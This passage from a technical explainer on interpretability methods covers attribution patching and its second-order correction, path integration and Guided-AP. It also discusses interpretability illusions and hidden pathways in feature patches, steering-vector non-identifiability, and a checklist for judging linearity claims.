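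Top-token agreement is a weak test of linearity, though. An approximation can rank the right answer first even if its slope is wrong by a factor of four, and fitting β hides that error. Agreement also depends heavily on the relation. In OLMo-3-7B, Rohweder and colleagues found agreement of 87.5% for countries' capitals and 7.5% for people's fathers, after choosing the best β and layer for each.

### The second-order error term

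The forecast fails when the slope changes along the way, and we can estimate the error from how fast it starts to change. Write h(t) for the output at dose t. The gradient gives the slope at dose 0, h′(0) = (g·y)d, and the forecast assumes that the slope stays the same up to dose 1. Suppose it instead changes at a constant rate h″(0). The slope at dose t is then h′(0) + t h″(0), and its average between doses 0 and 1 is h′(0) + ½h″(0). The forecast is therefore off by ½h″(0). In terms of the Hessian H at the base activation,

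forecast error ≈ ½ d² yᵀHy

With the second-order term included, the prediction is exact if the response is quadratic along the path. Otherwise, the curvature changes along the path and leaves a remainder of at most L|d|³/6, where d is the shift and L is the fastest rate at which the Hessian changes on the path. Doubling the shift doubles the first-order term, quadruples the second-order term and multiplies this bound by eight.

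Zhang and Wang's *reliability score* divides the size of the second-order term by the size of the forecast:

R = |½ d² yᵀHy| / |(g·y) d|

A score near 0 suggests the forecast is accurate. A score of 1 means the correction is as large as the forecast, so adding it would either double the forecast or cancel it.

Adding the second-order term to the forecast gives a corrected forecast. For large patches, Zhang and Wang split the shift into K equal steps and use a new gradient and curvature at the start of each, which divides the bound on the remainder by K². Here is how this works for Y = s³, whose slope is 3s² and whose second derivative is 6s:

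| | s goes from 1 to 2 | s goes from −1 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient forecast | 3 | 6 |
| Second-order term | 3 | −12 |
| Reliability score | 1 | 2 |
| Corrected, one step | 6 | −6 |
| Corrected, two steps | 6.75 | 0 |
| Corrected, five steps | 6.96 | 1.68 |
| Real change | 7 | 2 |

When s goes from 1 to 2, one correction removes three quarters of the error. When s goes from −1 to 1, the correction makes the prediction worse and gives it the wrong sign, because the curvature at −1 poorly approximates the curvature along the rest of the path.

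We can compute d² yᵀHy without writing out H, which would have over 4 million entries for one of GPT-Neo's activations. We compute the gradient, take its dot product with the shift d y, and differentiate the result. This gives H(d y), a *Hessian-vector product*, and its dot product with d y is d² yᵀHy.

The score uses only the slope and curvature at the starting point, so a low score doesn't prove linearity. For example, when the input to tanh, the S-shaped function from earlier, moves from 0 to 3, the gradient predicts a rise of 3, but the output rises by only 0.995. The score is still zero because tanh has zero curvature at 0. The score also fails to detect the nonlinearity of ReLU units, because their second derivative is zero on both sides of the threshold.

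A high score doesn't mean one correction will be enough, either. For the attention weight that rises from 0.002 to 0.88, the score is 4, a clear warning. One correction raises the forecast only from 0.02 to 0.10. Five steps bring it to 0.92, close to the real rise of about 0.88.

### How well the correction works

Zhang and Wang tested the correction on models from the GPT-2, Pythia, Qwen2.5, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 families, with 124 million to 9 billion parameters. They patched attention heads one at a time and measured the change in the log-probability of the correct next token. Each error below is an average over the five heads with the largest real effects, given as a percentage of the range of real effects. "Names" is the indirect object task with the names swapped, and "facts" is a set of factual prompts in which they replaced one token with a random one. The last column is for path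 integration, which adds up gradients along the whole shift.

| Model and task | Gradient | Corrected, one step | Corrected, five steps | Path integration, ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.78% | 8.42% | 3.54% | not run |
| GPT-2 small, names | 18.07% | 12.00% | 2.97% | 3.30% |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.34% | 47.48% | 18.03% | 17.26% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.19% | 50.50% | 48.69% | not run |
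| Pythia-410M, facts | 68.65% | 65.58% | 64.41% | 63.91% |

On name prediction in Llama, one correction step cut the error by more than half, and five steps cut it by 82%. On the same task in Pythia-410M, one step more than doubled the error. Zhang and Wang explain that the patches there were too large for a single correction, as in the example where s goes from −1 to 1.

The correction can affect which components a researcher studies. Head L4H11 in GPT-2 small, which detects repeated names, has the seventh-largest effect on name prediction, 0.765. The gradient estimate was only 0.174, which ranked the head 27th. The corrected estimate was 0.404, which moved it up to 12th, and its reliability score of 1.32 would have been a reason to check it.

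Some of the remaining errors are hard to explain by curvature. If the response is smooth, path integration must converge on the exact effect of the patch as the number of steps grows. But for Pythia-410M's name prediction, its error was 17.26% with 10 steps and 18.47% with 35. On facts, every method's error stayed high. Perhaps the output jumps sharply between steps, or the gradients and the patches didn't measure quite the same thing. Anyone using these methods should first check on a few patches that the error approaches zero as steps are added.

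Zhang and Wang's other main finding is that the curvature through the whole rest of the model was 2 to 66 times larger than the curvature of an MLP unit's own activation function, and that the two had almost no correlation (r = 0.04). Correcting forecasts with the activation function's curvature gave errors above 750%, far worse than no correction. So later layers can make the response nonlinear even when the patched component is nearly linear, and we have to measure the curvature through all of them.

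The reliability score detected failures moderately well. In 3,600 cases from Pythia-410M, Zhang and Wang counted a forecast as a failure if it was off by more than 50%. A threshold of 0.3 detected 89% of the failures, but only 36% of the forecasts it flagged had failed. The AUC was 0.70. It rose above 0.97 in every model when they excluded the quarter of cases with the smallest patches or the smallest effects, where a trivial absolute error can be a large percentage. The paper gives two different figures for the share of Pythia-410M's components flagged at the same threshold, 40% and 7%, so it's hard to predict how many patches a tester would have to recheck.

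These errors also depend on the output measure. For MLP units in Pythia-410M's last layer, the gradient's error was 33% for a single logit, 39% for a logit difference and 41% for a log-probability, the measure Zhang and Wang mostly used.

### Path integration

*Integrated gradients* replaces the slope at the start of the patch with the average slope along the whole path:

change in output = d × (average of g·y between doses 0 and 1)

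This is exact if we average over every point, because integrating the slope of a smooth function gives its total change. In practice we take the gradient at a limited number of doses. For Y = s³, the actual change from s = −1 to s = 1 is 2. Gradients at the midpoints of five equal steps give 1.92, and five second-order corrections give 1.68.

A single gradient can predict the patch's effect well if we take it at dose 0.5. The prediction is then exact whenever the output is quadratic in the dose, and it doesn't require a Hessian. When s goes from 1 to 2, the prediction is 6.75, which is closer to the true change of 7 than the one-step corrected prediction of 6. When s goes from −1 to 1, the prediction is 0, which is still wrong but much closer than the corrected prediction of −6.

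In Zhang and Wang's experiments, five second-order steps took about as much compute as ten steps of path integration. The two methods' accuracy was statistically indistinguishable on seven of nine tasks, and the second-order method was slightly more accurate on the other two.

### Correcting many forecasts with a few exact patches

*Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) introduces another approach, Guided-AP. On a single prompt, many components' forecast errors have the same sign. Guided-AP therefore patches a small sample of components exactly, takes the median of their forecast errors, and adds it to the forecasts for the unpatched components. It uses its remaining exact patches on the components with the largest forecasts.

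Suppose the errors in a sample of five are 0.01, 0.02, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.9. The median, 0.02, is a sensible correction for a typical component, but the mean, 0.196, would make most forecasts worse. The median worked better than the mean in all nine combinations of model and task that Zhang and colleagues tried.

The baseline for Guided-AP used the same computing time to run exact patches for the largest predicted effects and left the other predictions uncorrected. On MLP units in Gemma-2-9B, Guided-AP's average error was 17% lower than the baseline's for name prediction, 20% lower for subject-verb agreement and 26% lower for facts. On Qwen3 models with 14 and 32 billion parameters, it was 11–24% lower.

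The median error used for the correction has to come from a representative sample of components. When Zhang and colleagues took it from the components with the largest predictions instead, the correction increased the total error in eight of the nine settings.

A second version of Guided-AP uses the fact that the error in a component's forecast tends to recur from prompt to prompt. It measures this error on some calibration prompts, then corrects the component's average forecast over many new ones. For attention heads on factual prompts in two Qwen models, this reduced the error of the averages by 75–79%, though the only comparison was with uncorrected forecasts. The method must be used on about 500 to 2,700 prompts before it saves as much computation as calibration requires. On name prediction in Qwen2.5-7B, the correction increased the error by 52%, probably because the calibration favoured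 components with large forecasts.

The same idea would work for one feature direction and thousands of prompt pairs. A tester could run the actual feature patch on a random sample of pairs, average the forecast errors, and add that average to the mean forecast for the rest. The mean is the right choice because the goal is to correct an average. The tester should still report the sample errors, because they are the evidence of nonlinearity and the correction removes them from the final number.

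### Which method to use

The costs below are per prompt pair, in addition to the ordinary runs on the two prompts:

| What the tester wants to know | Method | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Which of many directions, layers and positions are worth testing | Gradient | One backward pass for all of them |
| How much the response curves at the base activation | Hessian-vector product | One forward and two backward passes per direction |
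| How the slope changes along the path | Gradients at several doses | One forward and one backward pass per dose |
| What the patch actually does | Exact patch | One forward pass per patch |

Nanda estimates that a backward pass takes about twice as long as a forward pass. For a single direction at a single position, the exact patch is therefore faster than the gradient estimate, as well as more accurate. The gradient saves time only when there are many patches to compare.

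Finding the size of an effect by path integration takes a lot of computation. Zhang and Wang estimate that ten steps for each of Llama-3.1-8B's 1,024 heads would take about 25 GPU-days per task. That is 10,240 forward and backward passes per prompt, about 30 times the computation of patching every head exactly.

The second-order correction takes less compute if we calculate it for all components together. In Pythia-410M, calculating it this way took 2.2 seconds per prompt, compared with 0.8 seconds for the gradient alone. Zhang and Wang describe computing one Hessian-vector product for all the components and then reading off each component's share. That share also includes the component's interactions with all the others, so it isn't the correction for patching that component alone. For a feature patch, we should compute the product with only the shift d y.

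For one feature, several exact patches at different doses test linearity better than any of the forecasts, and eight doses take only eight forward passes. The Hessian-vector product still helps measure curvature very close to the base activation, where rounding error can swamp a second difference.

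## When the size of the gap misleads

Testers can run the patch and compute the gap correctly and still draw the wrong conclusion. The gap can be close to zero even when the model never uses the direction, and it can be large even when the feature matters a lot.

### A small gap from a direction the model doesn't use

Makelov and colleagues built a linear network to show how a patch can succeed for the wrong reason. The network takes a number x, computes three hidden values (h₁, h₂, h₃) = (x, 0, x) and outputs 2h₂ + h₃, which always equals x. The input reaches the output only through the third unit. The first unit is *causally disconnected*, because it varies with the input but does not affect the output. The second is *dormant*, because it would affect the output if it changed, but it is always 0.

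Let x be −1 on the base prompt and 1 on the counterfactual prompt. We can now patch along different directions:

| Run | h₁ | h₂ | h₃ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Counterfactual | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Patch along h₁ | 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Patch along h₂ | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Patch along (1, 1, 0)/√2 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 1 |

Patching either unit alone has no effect, but patching along the direction halfway between them closes the gap completely. The difference in h₁ determines how far the patch moves the activation. Half of that movement goes into h₂, which affects the output but never equals 1 on any real input.

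In any model, a search for the direction with the biggest patching effect can find one even in a component that contributes nothing. Let Δ be the difference between the two activations and w the gradient of the output with respect to the activation. In a linear model, replacing the whole activation changes the output by w·Δ, while patching along a unit vector y changes it by (Δ·y)(w·y). For example, if Δ is (2, 0) and w is (0, 2) in the first two units and both are zero elsewhere, replacing the whole activation has no effect. But patching along the direction halfway between Δ and w changes the output by 2, more than patching along any other direction.

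Patching along w or Δ always has the same effect as the full patch, so directions derived from the weights or from mean differences are less prone to this problem than directions trained to change the output.

Makelov and colleagues found a real example in GPT-2 small, in the task of predicting the name that isn't repeated. Four attention heads pass a signal to the name mover heads for whether the repeated name came first or second. They used distributed alignment search (DAS) to train one direction for this signal in the residual stream after layer 8, and another inside that layer's MLP. Earlier research had found that this MLP contributes little. They then patched between prompts with the names in opposite orders. The right answer is the same in both prompts, so a successful patch makes the model choose the wrong name. The table gives the reduction in the model's preference for the right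 name, where 100% removes the preference and anything higher reverses it.

| What they patched | In the MLP | In the residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The trained direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The disconnected part alone | 0% | 13.9% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

The MLP's hidden activation has 3,072 entries, but its output matrix maps them to only 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions are disconnected, meaning they have no effect on anything later. Removing the disconnected part of the MLP direction eliminated most of the direction's effect, and patching the whole MLP activation slightly strengthened the right answer. The residual-stream direction passed both checks. Makelov and colleagues defined its disconnected part as the part that doesn't affect the name movers' queries.

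They also compared how widely real activations spread along the two parts of the MLP direction, and found that the disconnected part separated the two name orders much better than the part that affects the output. When they replaced the MLP's weights with random numbers, they found a direction with an even stronger effect, which is hard to explain if the trained model had learned to use the original direction.

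They recommend patching in the residual stream because everything computed earlier at that token position has to pass through it, but a residual connection carries the real signal around an MLP.

### The dispute over the word "illusion"

Makelov and colleagues call the MLP result an interpretability illusion. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom had developed DAS, reject the label in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They see such results as discoveries about how networks distribute information.

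They argue that the check also rejects good directions. In the tiny network, the right direction is clearly h₃, (0, 0, 1). But the output 2h₂ + h₃ doesn't change if h₃ rises by 2 and h₂ falls by 1, so even this direction has a disconnected part, (0, −0.4, 0.8). Patching with the remainder, (0, 0.4, 0.2), keeps only 20% of the effect.

That figure comes from leaving the remainder at its reduced length. If we rescale it to length 1, as the feature-patch formula requires, it keeps 100% of the effect. Wu and colleagues write in a footnote that rescaling would make the result worse, but here it improves the result. This only partly supports the check, because the misleading direction (1, 1, 0) also keeps 100%. The output depends on only one combination of the three units, so removing the disconnected part leaves the same direction whichever one we start with. The check can distinguish good directions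 from bad ones only where later layers depend on many dimensions, as in GPT-2.

More generally, Wu and colleagues are right that real activations vary in ways that later layers ignore, so a direction that follows this variation will often have a disconnected part. A large drop after removing that part is a reason for suspicion but not proof.

They also dispute the evidence from GPT-2. The MLP patch changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they interpret as a failure to find anything. They add that a percentage reduction can exaggerate a tiny change, since going from a probability of 0.505 to 0.5025 counts as about 50%. This objection has less force here, because the average logit difference before patching was about 3.5, or odds of 33 to 1. A reduction of 46.7% is then about 1.6 logits, which should count in a linearity test even if the top answer stays the same. Their criticism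 of a second experiment, on factual recall, is stronger, because Makelov and colleagues trained and tested each direction on the same single pair of facts.

The MLP might also contain two real signals that normally cancel, and the patch might change only one of them. Makelov and colleagues think this is possible but unlikely, because they argue that such a direction should exist in almost every MLP between two components that communicate. The disagreement has since narrowed. Atticus Geiger, who co-wrote the reply, also co-wrote the ICLR 2024 version of Makelov and colleagues' paper, which says that the effect is strongest when the direction overfits a small dataset.

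Under either description, a small gap from such a patch is poor evidence about how the model handles the two real prompts. The simplest check is to patch the full activation at the same place. If the full patch has a much smaller effect than the feature patch, the direction needs further evidence.

### Activations that real inputs never produce

A feature patch combines one number from one prompt with the rest of the activation from another, and perhaps no real input produces that combination. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose the natural activations for one class fill a disc of radius r, centred at the origin. Copying the first coordinate of (r, 0) into (0, r) gives (r, r), which is outside the disc, 1.41r from its centre. The researchers also prove this can happen for almost any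 shape except a box aligned with the coordinates. In language models, they found that mean-difference patches, sparse autoencoder reconstructions and DAS all produced activations that diverged from natural ones.

This divergence is often harmless. If later layers don't use the unnatural part, the output is the same as without it. If they use only the sign of a value, its unusual size doesn't matter. But the divergence can switch on a *hidden pathway*, a part of the network that is inactive on real inputs.

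Grant and colleagues give an example with three ReLU units whose outputs add up to a score, where a positive score means class A. The third unit computes x₁ + x₂ − x₃ − x₄ and outputs the result if it is positive.

| Activation | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class A: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Class A: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Class B: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
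| Class B: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First class B activation plus the mean difference: (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The mean difference between the classes is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding it to the first class B activation gives a score of 0.5, the same as the second class A activation. The gap is zero, but the whole score comes from a unit that no real input activates.

If we instead set the projection to its value for that class A activation, as a feature patch does, the shift is two thirds as long. Unit 3 is then exactly at its threshold and the score stays at 0. At dose 1.5, the shift equals the full mean difference and the gap closes. A larger dose can therefore close a gap by activating something the model doesn't normally use. This is another reason not to conclude much from GPT-Neo's near-zero mean gap at dose 2.

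Unnatural activations can also create a gap. Grant and colleagues added a third class, C, and a second input for context. After the same patch, the network chose class A when the context value was below 0.75. It chose class C when the value was between 0.75 and 1, although no real activation would give C in that range. A test that used only context values below 0.75 would have missed the switch to C.

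The same problem affects the interaction, because two of its four runs, the feature patch and the reverse patch, use mixed activations. A nonzero interaction still proves that the model is nonlinear, but the nonlinearity may occur at activations that real prompts never produce.

To reduce the divergence between patched and natural activations, Grant and colleagues add a penalty when training the DAS direction. For each patch, they average natural activations that have the feature values the patch should produce, then penalise the patched activation's distance from that average. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, a small penalty reduced the divergence without making the patches less accurate. In a synthetic task, the penalty alone cut one measure of divergence from 0.032 to 0.007, and the trained directions transferred better to new classes.

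They describe this as a first step, since smaller divergence doesn't rule out hidden pathways. An average of natural activations can also be unnatural. In their ReLU example, the average for class A is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), which has a score of 0, so a patch that matched this target exactly would fail. The remedy also doesn't help with a direction that comes from the model's weights, because there is nothing to train.

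### Testing for hidden pathways

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, found that measuring how far a patched activation is from the nearest natural ones doesn't work as a check. They planted hidden pathways in four language models with up to 7 billion parameters and set the thresholds so that no test prompt activated the pathways. They then switched the pathways off to see which successful patches depended on them.

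In one of Liu and Chen's tasks, the model had to choose "he" or "she" after prompts such as "The king from Paris said that". Distance to the nearest natural activation had an AUC of only 0.21–0.46 for detecting successes that depended on a planted pathway. An AUC below 0.5 means that these patches tended to be closer to natural activations than the genuinely successful ones. They suggest that a planted pathway lets a small shift change the answer, while a genuine success often needs a larger one.

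They got better results by looking at later layers. Their test repeats the patch while holding every later MLP unit within the range it takes on real prompts with the same answer, then measures how much of the logit difference disappears. The AUC was 0.82–1.00 when the planted pathway pushed individual units outside their normal ranges. It fell to 0.39–0.70 in the three larger models when every unit stayed within its range and only the combination of activations was unusual.

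Training the direction made the problem much worse. On the gender task, when DAS trained a direction in a model planted with the easily detected kinds of pathway, 81–100% of its successes depended mostly on those pathways. This supports Makelov and colleagues' warning that a search for an effective direction will find a shortcut if there is one.

Natural shortcuts seem to be rare. In unmodified models, the test flagged at most 0.8% of successful patches with any standard method, and at most 0.2% for mean differences on the gender task. The main exception came when Liu and Chen trained DAS on Qwen2.5-7B with the most important directions excluded. The test then flagged about 30% of the successes on subject-verb agreement. These results are reassuring for ordinary feature patches, but a low flag rate doesn't rule out shortcuts. With planted pathways that kept every unit in its normal range,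 the same threshold caught at most 2.6% of the successes that depended on them.

### Many directions can have the same effect

Even without hidden pathways, a small gap doesn't show that we have found the only direction that works, or the one the model uses. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* makes this argument for steering. Let J be the matrix of derivatives of the logits with respect to the activation. If Jv₀ = 0 for some nonzero vector v₀, then J(v + v₀) = Jv, so steering with v + v₀ changes the logits by the same amount as steering with v, to first order. The same is true for any multiple of v₀, so there are infinitely many equivalent steering vectors.

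The number of such vectors depends on the layer and on what we measure. Makelov and colleagues found no direction in GPT-2 small's residual stream after layer 8 that left all later components unaffected. Far more directions have no first-order effect on a single observable than on all the logits, because the observable's gradient is just one vector. In GPT-Neo's 2,048-dimensional residual stream, the directions perpendicular to that gradient form a 2,047-dimensional subspace, and none of them has a first-order effect on the observable.

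The argument has to change for feature patches because they use the direction twice, once to measure the difference between the prompts and once to move the activation. Adding a disconnected part to a steering vector does not affect the output, but in a patch direction it changes how far the patch moves the activation. This is why the patch along (1, 1, 0) had an effect.

Many directions still have no gap. In a linear model whose runs differ only at the patched activation, the gap is zero whenever (Δ·y)(w·y) equals the output difference between the prompts. In the tiny network, with Δ = (2, 0, 2) and w = (0, 2, 1), this holds for (1, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1), (0, 2, 1) and (1, 0, 1), each rescaled to length 1, and the first two are perpendicular. Each pair of prompts gives only one equation, while a direction in GPT-Neo has 2,047 free values, so even if a direction had no gap on any of Dunefsky and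 Cohan's 300 pairs, many other directions would generally have none either.

The experiments in the steering paper are less convincing than its argument. The paper steered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct towards five traits, such as formality, and then added random perpendicular vectors to the steering vectors. The average difference in trait scores was 0.12–0.13 standard deviations, which is negligible by the usual threshold of 0.2. But we would expect a random vector to do little in a space with thousands of dimensions, whether or not it satisfies Jv₀ = 0. In a larger test with 50 random vectors, the average difference for sentiment was 0.27–0.29, above the threshold.

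One result compares two vectors for sentiment in Llama, a mean difference and a principal component (the direction in which the activations vary most). They pointed in partly opposite directions, with a cosine similarity of −0.54, but their effects differed by only 0.19 standard deviations. However, the sign of a principal component is arbitrary, so its negative would have been equally valid. Two vectors also have similar effects when both effects are small, so this comparison is informative only where steering clearly changes the trait.

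A small gap is evidence that shifting the activation along this direction is enough to produce the counterfactual output. To argue that the direction represents gender, we need other evidence, such as how it was derived from the weights, which tokens have the highest dot products with it, or a small gap on a second observable.

### Readouts that move by construction

Some researchers measure a patch's effect with a probe instead of the model's output. If the probe reads the patched activation, its score changes regardless of what the model computes afterward. For a probe that computes p·x, a feature patch changes the score by d(p·y). If the probe uses the feature direction itself, the patched score equals the counterfactual score exactly, so the gap is zero in every model.

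Sun and Kazakov (2026) handled this problem well in *Tool-Call Dependency Structure is Linearly Decodable in LLM Agent Residual Streams*. They studied Qwen3-32B as a customer-service agent that calls tools, such as one that looks up an order. Their probe predicted, with an AUC of 0.869, whether the result of one call supplied an input to a later call. They then patched activations at the earlier call, using 80 pairs of cases that differed in one dependency.

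The probe's score rose by up to 0.016. Sun and Kazakov call this effect "partly definitional", because the patched layer was one of the probe's inputs. They therefore also measured the score at the later call, whose activations they hadn't patched, and it rose by 0.0082 (95% confidence interval 0.0055 to 0.0113). This smaller rise is evidence that the information travelled through the model. But the agent's next tool call never changed, so they don't claim that the representation controls behaviour.

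Reading a later layer at the same token would not have fully solved the problem, because the residual stream carries the added vector forward and a probe there can respond to it even if no other component does. A change at a later token can only have arrived through attention. A logit difference is still the best readout for a linearity test.

### Easy to separate, but nonlinear in effect

A linear probe can read a feature almost perfectly even when the feature's effects aren't additive. Bigoulaeva, Rohweder and colleagues (2026), in *Patches of Nonlinearity*, found this for instructions in OLMo-2 models with 1 and 7 billion parameters. They used pairs of tasks with the same query but different instructions, such as giving an adjective's antonym or its comparative form. A linear probe on the activation at the instruction's last token, which they call an *instruction vector*, identified the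 task with more than 98% accuracy across 200 rewordings of each instruction.

To test the vectors' effects, they replaced the instruction with a filler token, leaving only the query. They then patched the instruction vector into the filler's position at one layer or two at once, and measured how far the right answer rose in the model's ranking and how much its logit increased. Patching two layers together had a significantly larger effect than the sum of the effects of patching each alone, across all the models and tasks.

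The ranking results are weak evidence of nonlinearity because the paper uses reciprocal rank, which is 1 for the top token, 0.1 for the 10th and 0.01 for the 100th. If one patch moves the answer from 100th to 10th and a second moves it from 10th to 1st, the gains are 0.09 and 0.9, even if both patches add the same amount to the logit.

The logit results are more convincing. The patch at the later layer overwrites what the earlier patch passed on at that position, so in a linear model the two patches together would do less than the sum of their separate effects, as long as the overwritten part was helping. Bigoulaeva and colleagues found that they did more. The difference between two answers' logits would have been an even better measure because, as they note, a patch with a large activation can raise every logit.

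They suggest that instruction vectors select which later circuits process the query. They traced the strongest attention paths from the end of the instruction in the 1-billion-parameter models and found that the active heads were similar across tasks in the early layers but different in the later ones. This would explain the interaction, because a vector that selects a circuit can have little effect until the circuit also receives the information it needs.

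A patch at one layer could then recover almost nothing, as with the repetition-detecting head L5H5 in GPT-2 small. Patching several layers together or doing the reverse patch would show that the feature matters.

### A checklist for published claims

When a paper claims that a model's output is linear in a feature, these questions are worth asking:

1. Where did the direction come from? If the researchers trained it to change the output, did they test it on new prompts?
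2. Did they patch the residual stream, and does the feature patch do much more than a full patch at the same place?
3. Did the two prompts' projections differ enough for the patch to do anything?
4. Did they measure a logit difference, or a probe that reads the activation they patched?
5. Do they report the absolute gap and the results for individual pairs, as well as the average?
6. Did they run the reverse patch, several doses and random directions with shifts of the same size?
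7. Were the doses within the feature's natural range, and did later units stay within theirs?
8. Does the claim go beyond the test? A small gap at one dose may show that a direction is enough to change the output, but not that the response is a straight line or that the model uses no other direction.
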